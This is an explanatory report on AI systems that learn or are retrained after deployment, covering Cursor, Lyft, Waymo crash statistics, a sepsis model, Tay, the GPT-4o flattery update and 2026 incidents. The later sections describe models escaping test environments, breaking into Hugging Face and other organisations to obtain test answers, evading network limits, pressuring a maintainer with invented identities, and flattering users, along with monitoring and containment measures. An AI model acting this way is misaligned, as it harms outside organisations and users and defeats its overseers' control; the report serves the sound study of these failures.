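The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and each update takes 1.5 to 2 hours, including collecting data for the next one.

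### How Lyft's matching system learns

Lyft's driver-matching system learns with less supervision than either Cursor product because nobody tests each change before it takes effect. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system works.

Every few seconds, the software lists all waiting riders and available drivers and chooses which to match. Sending each rider the nearest driver can work badly because it ignores where the driver will end up. The system therefore estimates how much a driver at a given place and time is likely to earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am earns $300 and another earns $150, the estimate is the average, $225.

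After each match, the system updates the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

V(s) is the value of the driver's current place and time, r is the fare, V(s′) is the value at the destination, and d is the length of the trip. The discount factor γ has the same role as before, and α controls how quickly the estimate changes. Suppose the estimate for a driver in Oakland is $225, and the driver gets a $45 trip to San Francisco, where the discounted value is $200. The trip and what follows are worth $245, $20 more than the estimate. If α is 0.1, the estimate rises by $2, to $227. When a driver waits without work, the estimate falls.

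The system scores possible matches with the same comparison, allowing for cancellations, and picks the combination with the highest total.

Lyft decided against a deep neural network because it wasn't transparent enough for such an important system. The system it uses instead has separate estimates for each area, time and type of vehicle, so engineers can draw them on a map. In Miami, the estimates rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and fell again a few days later. Learning changes these estimates but not the rule that turns them into matches. A bad estimate might send too many drivers to one neighbourhood, but the system can't learn to deceive a rider, because it can only match drivers or leave them idle.

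### Testing a system that affects everyone at once

Lyft couldn't use an ordinary A/B test, because both groups of riders would have shared the same drivers. If the new method had moved drivers to better places for one group, the other would have benefited too, and the test would have underestimated the improvement.

Lyft instead ran switchback experiments, which turn the new method on and off for a whole city at a time. In a simplified version, a random draw decides whether the new method runs in the first hour, and the second hour gets the opposite. A week later, the order reverses, so each hour of the week runs once with each method. Lyft had to use blocks of more than four hours because most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch. It also discarded the data from just before and after each switch.

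The tests ran for about a month across Lyft's markets in 2021. With the new method, the share of requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

These results are good evidence that the new method was better than the old one, but they don't show how much of the gain came from learning in use. The new method also looked further ahead, since the old one didn't take drivers' future earnings into account in this way. Other companies had already used systems that learn these values from past trips and then keep them fixed for, say, a week. To isolate the benefit of learning in use, Lyft would have had to alternate between its learning system and one with fixed values.

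### How Waymo updates its cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, develops its software with three connected systems. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver that controls the car, a Simulator that trains and tests the Driver, and a Critic that looks for faults in its driving.

In Waymo's simulations, the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, so if the Driver brakes suddenly, the car behind it has to brake too. Waymo (2026) considers this essential for reinforcement learning, and also uses the simulations to test the Driver on rare events before its cars meet them on the road. The Critic examines both real and simulated driving. According to an outsider's notes, *Waymo Safety Methodology*, the faults it finds lead to new training data, and the improved Driver then has to pass simulator tests and a safety review before release.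 Waymo's cars thus learn from real driving through periodic retraining.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) sets out twelve criteria for deciding whether residual risk is acceptably low. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, all at Waymo, describe the review as a risk assessment for a new deployment in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025). Waymo acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to decide whether the risk is low enough.

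### Driverless crash rates

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, published an independent study of crash reports that operators had filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the researchers removed duplicates and incidents in which the automation was off, then judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, which is 68% below the roughly 200 expected at the rate of human drivers in the same places.

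More recent figures on Waymo's safety website show that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% figure implies about three such crashes instead of 58.

| City | IIHS: crashes a person would report, 2021–2024 | Waymo: crashes with any injury, to June 2026 |
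|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

The two columns measure different kinds of crash over different periods, and IIHS had data on few miles driven in Austin. Even so, the San Francisco results differ surprisingly widely. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the low IIHS figure may reflect inconsistent judgments about which crashes people would report.

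The large reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports for San Francisco depends heavily on the human rate it uses for comparison. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles there and 0.56 in Phoenix, while the human rates were 6.71 and 1.95. Waymo adjusts the human rates to reflect where its cars drive most in each city, and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. Both steps are reasonable, but the estimate of unreported crashes is national, and Waymo concedes that it may not fit each city.

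Both studies compare Waymo's cars with all human drivers, including drunk and sleepy ones, and Streetsblog objects in its headline that this standard is far too low. Waymo would find it hard to compare its cars with only sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### What the crash records leave out

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the kinds of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it can include operators other than Waymo. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, while human-driven cars hit and were hit equally often.

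Jang also found that empty cars make driverless crashes look milder. About half of the driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside. In one comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with someone inside, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars. It adds that crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

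The operators write the crash descriptions themselves, which can mislead researchers. Jang had a language model classify the descriptions and compared its answers with other fields on the federal form. In 26 crashes, the contact points on the vehicles indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang attributes the discrepancy to the operators' wording. In at least 46% of the crashes where the form listed a police agency, the description didn't mention the police.

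Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software. Waymo explains that dividing the miles between versions would leave too little data for a reliable comparison, but a bad version could go unnoticed in the total. If one release had twice the usual rate of injury crashes and drove 5 million miles before Waymo replaced it, it would have added about three crashes to a total of roughly 180.

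The public crash reports include software version numbers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) sorts 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 into three software versions. It estimates the miles driven in each city from Waymo's published totals, but calculating a crash rate for each version would also require the miles that version drove. Federal rules don't require operators to report mileage. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes by cars from Waymo's former competitor Cruise, but it could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

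Waymo's total mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths, but that total combines miles from many software versions. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths statistically, and it groups deaths with serious injuries. Its comparison leaves out freeways, and none of its current cities gets much snow.

### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

Waymo's averages don't show how much a fixed version deteriorates as its surroundings change. Hospital software shows this more clearly, because some hospitals used the same model before and after a sudden change in their patients. The Epic Sepsis Model predicts which patients may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and warns staff. It doesn't use reinforcement learning, but *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes its first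 version as a regression model with static coefficients, so that version could not adapt.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the sepsis model's alerts as COVID-19 arrived. Between the third week before each health system's first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. If the model had kept flagging the same share of patients, it would have sent about 620 alerts a day. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

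This doesn't prove the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, but they point out that even correct alerts can disrupt an overstretched ward, and that the usual response to a sepsis alert is designed for bacterial infections and might not suit COVID-19. A model can therefore cause problems when conditions change, even if its predictions stay accurate.

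Later studies found poor performance but did not establish that it had worsened over time. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in 2023. Version 1 of the model detected only 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The model may have been just as inaccurate in those departments when it was new.

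Epic released version 2 in November 2022 and trains it on data from the hospitals that use it. A newer study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 (chance is 0.5). There were also many false alerts. This range compares places rather than periods, so it doesn't measure drift, but it suggests that approval based on one hospital's results may not be enough for another.

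The choice of measure can matter more than these differences. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint covering 31,951 hospital stays, reports an AUC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began. Counting every prediction separately gave an AUC of 0.62. Nurses see a succession of alerts during a shift, so the second measure is probably closer to their experience. A hospital that monitors only the first could miss a problem its staff already know about.

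Letting the model learn continuously might not have solved the problem, because doctors who respond to an alert may prevent the predicted sepsis. The record would then show an alert without sepsis, and a model that learned from it might stop warning about similar patients. Tab only has to register whether a programmer pressed a key, but software that learns in a hospital has to distinguish a false alarm from a successful treatment.

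### Frequent feedback and rare harm

A direct test of learning after deployment would give three copies of the same system to similar groups of people over the same months. One copy would stay frozen, one would get periodic updates, and one would keep learning. None of these records contains such a test. Cursor compared versions of its own models, Lyft compared a learning system with an older method, and Waymo compared its cars with human drivers. Most of the records also come from the systems' operators, who can choose what to publish.

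Azagirre and colleagues noted in 2023 that companies used live reinforcement learning mainly in games, simulations and relatively low-risk applications. The good results from Cursor and Lyft may therefore be due as much to the tasks as to the method. A bad suggestion from Tab distracts the user for a moment, and a poor match at Lyft means a few minutes' wait.

The amount of feedback differs between systems as much as the seriousness of a mistake does. Suppose that users accept 25% of Tab's suggestions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% relative change in that rate, at the usual 5% significance level, Cursor would need about 470,000 suggestions from each of two versions. If one request in ten led to a suggestion, Tab would produce enough for both versions in a little over half an hour.

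To have the same chance of detecting that a new version had doubled the rate of injury crashes, currently 0.67 per million miles, Waymo would have to drive the old and new versions about 35 million miles each. The combined 70 million miles is about what its whole fleet drove between February 2026, when it passed 200 million miles, and the end of June. By then, the new version would have had about 47 injury crashes, compared with 23 for the old one. Waymo therefore has to find most bad updates before release, or learn from milder events such as near misses.

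## Incidents in training, testing and use

Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate how often its cars crash. Developers of language models rarely publish anything comparable, and most of what the public knows about the models' failures comes from accounts of single incidents, usually written by the company responsible. Two of the best-known incidents, in 2016 and 2025, involved chatbots the public was already using. In 2026, several companies disclosed that models still in training or testing had broken into other organisations' computers.

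### What Tay learned from its users

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and told people it would get smarter the more they chatted with it. Within a day it had posted racist and antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline.

Microsoft had relied on filters and on pre-release trials with groups of users. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, wrote two days after the release that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the weakness that a coordinated group of users exploited. The harm fell on the people and groups that Tay insulted, few of whom had chosen to talk to it.

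Much of Tay's racist output involved no learning, although Barrington, like many others, describes the incident as users teaching a chatbot to be racist. Tay would repeat a sentence if a user told it to, and many of its worst posts were repetitions of this kind. A frozen chatbot with the same feature would have posted the same things. Tay also made offensive remarks that nobody had dictated. It may have picked those up from users during the day or from the public data Microsoft used to build it. It is hard to tell which, because Microsoft never explained in any detail how Tay updated itself. Testing saved copies of Tay, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with their office assistants, would have helped to find out.

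Tay is good evidence that hostile users will attack a public chatbot within hours, but weak evidence about learning after deployment. Microsoft kept it offline, apart from a brief accidental return a week later, and in December 2016 replaced it with Zo, a chatbot that avoided politics and religion.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI acknowledged a week later that it had also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Users posted examples, including one in which the model praised somebody for stopping their medication.

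OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals. For this update it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but people also tend to rate agreeable answers highly. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes in the update, had weakened the main part of the reward, which had been limiting flattery.

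A small change in the mixture can be enough. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 with users. If user ratings make up a fraction w of the reward, the two answers earn

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The honest answer gets a higher reward when w is below one third. Above that, training favours flattery, even when quality counts for more than half of the reward.

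OpenAI relied on pre-release tests to catch such problems. The automatic test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' reaction. The A/B test could hardly have exposed the fault, because it measured much the same approval that the model had been trained to get. Williams and colleagues had seen this pattern with simulated users the year before.

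OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users at the time, and nobody knows how many of them acted on bad advice. The company then added tests for flattery and said it would treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release.

The model was retrained periodically on user feedback, and its parameters didn't change while people talked to it. That made recovery easier, because the company could go back to an intact earlier version. If the model had been changing every hour, its engineers would first have had to find the last good version. But the flattery still got through the separate approval step.

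### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. According to the company's first statement (OpenAI, 2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such work and had switched off the filters that block it in the public product, so that it could measure everything they could do. The main remaining protection for outsiders was the closed environment the models worked in, which had no direct internet access.

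The models found a way out and got online. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, so they broke into its systems and took the answers. They also used accounts on four other services without permission. OpenAI attributes this behavior to the models being fixated on solving the test. This is close to reward hacking, except that the shortcut was to take answers from another company's database.

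Hugging Face largely agreed about the motive. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. His colleagues still had to detect the intrusion, stop it and reconstruct what the agent had done.

OpenAI was evaluating these models, so the breach didn't come from an update to their parameters during the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had already emerged in the company's research environment in May, and that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment (making models behave as intended) as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

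Developers use simulators partly so that mistakes hurt nobody, which works only while the simulator stays closed. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* compares the ideal to a carmaker that lets its staff drive souped-up trucks in an enclosed arena, where they can wreck the trucks without endangering anyone outside. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests in the same article that the incident was more like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight onto people who weren't passengers. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in the test, much as pedestrians don't agree to share a sidewalk with a robot that is still learning, and unlike them it had no way of knowing that the test was going on.

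OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype, which it had never meant to release. It also asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done.

### Tests with an open connection

The breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 were simpler because its models didn't need to escape. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models hacked into real organisations. Each model was playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which it had to break into another machine on a network and find hidden information.

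Anthropic believed the exercises were closed, and the models' instructions indicated that they had no internet access. But an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and left them connected. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, which describes a later Anthropic filing to the American financial regulator, says the sessions involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one of them, a model gained administrator access, changed system settings and read an individual's personal information. Anthropic notified those affected. It found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

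The model may have mistaken a real system for a simulated one. Developers often worry about the opposite, that a model will recognise a simulation and behave better in it than in real life. A model told that it is in a closed exercise has some reason to treat a real company's server as part of the exercise. If so, training in mock environments carries its own risk, because it gives a model practice in doing things that are harmless only in those environments.

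Telling a model that its targets are real people may not stop an attack, however. The Associated Press describes another test that summer, in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Anthropic found that the model was very hard to turn away from the attack, even after it was told that the developers were real people.

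Meta and Google disclosed similar breaches in August and September. Both had used the same outside testing company, Irregular, which said the problem in Meta's case was one Anthropic had already disclosed.

### The pauses in training

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored the work piece by piece. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Besides the breach, the post cites early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest cyber capability threshold in OpenAI's safety framework.

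OpenAI also began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. It had previously concentrated on the training runs and internal uses that it considered riskiest, and had left some other runs with tools unmonitored. The company estimated that the monitoring would take roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

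Anthropic suspended certain evaluations and some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, according to IBTimes UK.

On 20 September, OpenAI's new arrangements failed in a smaller way, this time during training. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, an agent practising a search task got past the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after that.

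Under rules the company had published in August, staff who receive a highest-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this alert was highest-priority, the run continued about two hours longer than it should have. Detection was quick, and most of the delay came after a person had started to look.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and added blocks in two independent layers. It has also built a control system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. That system would have made little difference on 20 September, because the instruction itself was late. Work now also stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which addresses that delay more directly.

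These measures required engineers as well as computing power. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay of 30 November in which OpenAI says that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and calls for shared standards so that more cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

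### Training without the live internet

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had removed live internet access from all training of its frontier models, because alignment research, monitoring and the security of the internet were, it said, not yet good enough to allow it. It restated the policy on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the policy will last until better safeguards justify wider access, but that the company didn't say what those safeguards would be.

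The models now practise in what OpenAI calls an offline world, a stored and indexed copy of many web pages with browsers and other software. There, the models can search, read and click without accessing a real website.

According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI accepts that a live connection is useful for teaching a model to browse, but the connection also gives a capable, misaligned agent the chance to affect systems outside the company's control. Training on stored pages loses some realism. The pages don't change after they are saved, so an agent that learns to book flights on them might never see a fare rise between search and payment, or a site redesign its checkout. Nobody answers the agent's messages or complains about them, either. This is the sim-to-real gap again, and it matters commercially because OpenAI sells agents that browse the web and operate apps for their users.

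OpenAI says that live access to websites isn't necessary for training or for most evaluation. That may be right for general skills such as reading a page or filling in a form. To test this, researchers would have to train one agent on stored pages and another on live ones, then compare their success and mistakes on websites that neither had visited.

The policy also delays the model's first contact with the internet. Before a public release, OpenAI's employees use each new model for their ordinary work, and the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies at this stage more on the model's alignment, filters and monitoring than on isolation. So a model that has practised only on stored pages first uses live websites when it also has access to the company's own systems. Outsiders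 are better protected during training, when the model is least predictable, but internal use exposes them again before the public release.

Isolating models from the internet also has practical drawbacks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), from a Greek technology outlet, cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who explained in September that the company couldn't simply disconnect its models because training needs many different tools and resources, and thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Adler thought that separating the data centres from the internet would in practice mean moving the research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the gain in safety would justify this for a company acting alone.

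TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. The boundary is therefore still software that must let some traffic through and block the rest.

OpenAI tested that boundary by telling teams of its most capable agents to break out, and they used hundreds of billions of tokens trying. They found previously unknown software flaws, which the company has helped to fix. They found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors, according to OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). This does not show that no route exists, and the result depends on the monitors and on the agents that did the testing. The next model to train behind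 the boundary may well be better at finding flaws than those agents, and OpenAI acknowledges that stronger models may discover new weaknesses.

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think some of their unreleased models may never reach the public because the models are so hard to control. Anthropic, which had delayed a stage of training to strengthen security, pointed out that keeping a model inside the company doesn't eliminate the danger.

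### What a list of incidents can tell us

A single incident shows that a failure can happen, and a good account of it also explains how. The GPT-4o update failed because OpenAI had rewarded approval and then tested for approval. Engineers elsewhere can check for the same combination before it causes trouble, as Cursor's engineers could with their own reward. A list of incidents can't show how often such failures happen, because it leaves out the occasions when nothing went wrong.

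Anthropic's review found three incidents in 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000. But most of those runs presumably had no open connection, so the models in them couldn't have reached a real company. If only 300 runs had been connected by mistake (an invented number), the rate among them would have been one in a hundred. The lower rate measures how often Anthropic's tests went wrong overall, while the higher one measures how often they went wrong when the boundary was missing. Someone deciding whether to trust the boundary needs to know both.

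California's attorney general sued OpenAI in late 2026 and called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI disputes the suit's allegations. Whether 80 incidents represents a high or low rate depends on how many runs the company carried out and what the state counts as an incident. The incidents across the industry are also not all independent of one another, because a single testing company was involved in several.

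Failures in public use are also easier for outsiders to find. People who talked to Tay or GPT-4o could post what they saw the same day. Outsiders mostly depend on developers to look for and report incidents in training and testing. Google's model hacked three companies in May 2026, and Google confirmed it in September after a newspaper asked. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June. Australia's prime minister made the breach public on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The wave of disclosures in 2026 may therefore reflect more capable models, companies searching their old records more thoroughly, or both.

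Independent investigations have been limited so far. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour had begun in May. OpenAI has since given four outside organisations access to its models and internal records, and METR is to assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. If these assessors publish the number of runs as well as the number of failures, outsiders could begin to estimate failure rates.

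Even reliable incident rates wouldn't settle whether freezing a system is safer than letting it learn in use, because nobody knows how much Tay learned, GPT-4o was retrained between releases, and the models in the Hugging Face incident were being tested. Critics quoted by the Associated Press blame many of the 2026 incidents on lax security at the companies, and either approach would need better security. A system that learns after deployment normally has to be trained and tested first, so it carries the risk of a breach at that stage as well as the risks of learning among its users. Periodic retraining also carries the risk of a breach, since the developer has to prevent one for every new version.

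## Surveys of what risk people accept

A city or a company can't determine how many incidents are acceptable just by counting them, even if the count is complete. Researchers have tried to find out by studying the risks people already take (revealed preference) or by asking people what they would accept (expressed preference). The two methods can give quite different results.

### Inferring acceptance from behaviour

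The American engineer Chauncey Starr published the classic study of revealed preference in 1969. He reasoned that a society that has used a technology for decades has settled on a balance between its benefits and the deaths it causes. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes his two assumptions, that national accident records show consistent patterns and that these patterns last long enough to predict what people will accept in future.

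Starr estimated the risk of death and the benefit per person for several activities, and plotted voluntary and involuntary activities separately. He concluded from these plots that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones for the same benefit. He also suggested that the acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk from a technology that is twice as useful.

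Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and got different results. His curve for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. Without that point, involuntary risks rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, and voluntary risks with the power of 1.8.

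These two curves cross, so no single factor separates them. Each time the benefit doubles, the gap shrinks by a factor of 2^(6 − 1.8), or about 18. A gap of 1,000 would fall to 54 after one doubling and to 3 after two, and after a third the public would seem to prefer involuntary risks. That result isn't credible either, because a curve through three points is very weak evidence.

The estimates of benefit are also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, based on how much the economy might lose without it. Otway and Cohen estimated about $100, based on the electricity industry's output. Under the cube rule, that tenfold difference would change the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the supposed gap between voluntary and involuntary risks.

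Past behaviour is also hard to interpret. People act on the risks they perceive, while accident records show the actual risks. Starr noted that more people travelled by car as driving became safer, but Otway and Cohen pointed out that incomes roughly quadrupled over the same period, so more people could afford cars. Accident records also don't show whether people accepted a risk or had no way to avoid it.

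Starr attached caveats to his figures that others often left out when citing him. Otway and Cohen agree that choice and personal control seem to affect what risks people accept, but they reject the precise factor of 1,000.

### Asking people directly

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with nearly identical questions and 75 Americans recruited online (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

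Participants scored either the risks or the benefits of all 30 items, giving the lowest item 10 points and the others proportionally more. They then judged whether each risk was acceptable, too high, or low enough that it could be higher, and by what factor it would have to change. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one not worth reducing further. In 2013, the people who scored risks gave motor vehicles 50 points and wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was 50/7.9, or about 6.3.

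In 1978, respondents judged a risk to be too high in half of their answers. This is a problem for Starr's method, which treats the risks a society lives with as risks it accepts. By 2013 the share had fallen to 26%. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the main reason is probably that many of the activities had become safer, rather than that people's standards had dropped.

Participants also rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics. The 1978 study found that these characteristics formed two groups, dread and unknown risk. Dread risks are catastrophic, usually fatal and frightening at a gut level. Unknown risks are new, involuntary, slow to take effect and poorly understood. Later studies added lack of control to the dread group. The table shows some of the average ratings from 2013.

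| Technology | Involuntary | Controllable by the person exposed | Dreaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 1.8 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.0 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Nuclear power | 5.1 | 2.2 | 5.3 |

These characteristics help to explain why participants gave nuclear power a higher risk score than motor vehicles (64 against 50), although cars kill far more people. A passenger in a driverless car has about as little control as one in an aeroplane, so people may judge its risks more like those of flying. A system that keeps learning might seem worse still, because even its developers can't predict exactly how it will behave in the future. Neither study included such a system, so this is only a guess.

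The 1978 study had few participants, and they were similar to one another, but its ranking of risks correlated strongly (0.83) with the ranking from the 2013 study. Judgments of acceptable risk were less consistent. Participants in 1978 tended to accept somewhat higher risks from more beneficial activities, but those in 2013 did not. The 2013 participants, who were more diverse, also agreed less with one another about how much safer each activity should be.

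Some of the 2013 answers are hard to believe. Participants who had scored risks wanted skiing to be 12.1 times safer, but were content with smoking and almost content with handguns, which they had rated the riskiest item of all. The 12.1 is a geometric mean, which extreme answers affect less than an ordinary average. If half of the participants had been content with skiing as it was, the other half would have had to want it about 146 (12.1²) times safer. Some answers may have been matched to the wrong activities, which could also explain why the relationship with benefits disappeared. The figure of 7.9 for motor vehicles comes from the same answers, so it deserves some caution too.

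### How safe a driverless car must be

By Starr's reasoning, a driverless car as safe as a human driver should be acceptable, because it offers all the benefits of an ordinary car and more. But surveys suggest that many people want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers.

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in the Chinese city of Tianjin. About half answered questions about human-driven cars, and the rest answered questions about driverless ones. Each question gave a level of risk, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, and respondents could choose "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) later put similar questions to 549 people in South Korea.

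In both surveys, the researchers calculated how many times safer a driverless car should be, rather than asking people directly. They used the share of people who chose one of the two "accept" answers at each level of risk. They fitted a curve for each kind of car, found the level of risk on each curve that the same share of people would accept, and divided one by the other. The table shows the levels that half the respondents would accept, next to the actual death rates the researchers used for comparison.

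| Road deaths a year per million people | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted from human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Accepted from driverless cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Actual rate | 85 | 188 |

Dividing the first row by the second gives a ratio of 4.5 for South Korea and 4.2 for China. Averaged over acceptance rates from 30% to 80%, the ratios are 5.5 and 4.7, which the researchers summarise as four to five times as safe. People were less demanding about injuries, with average ratios of 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

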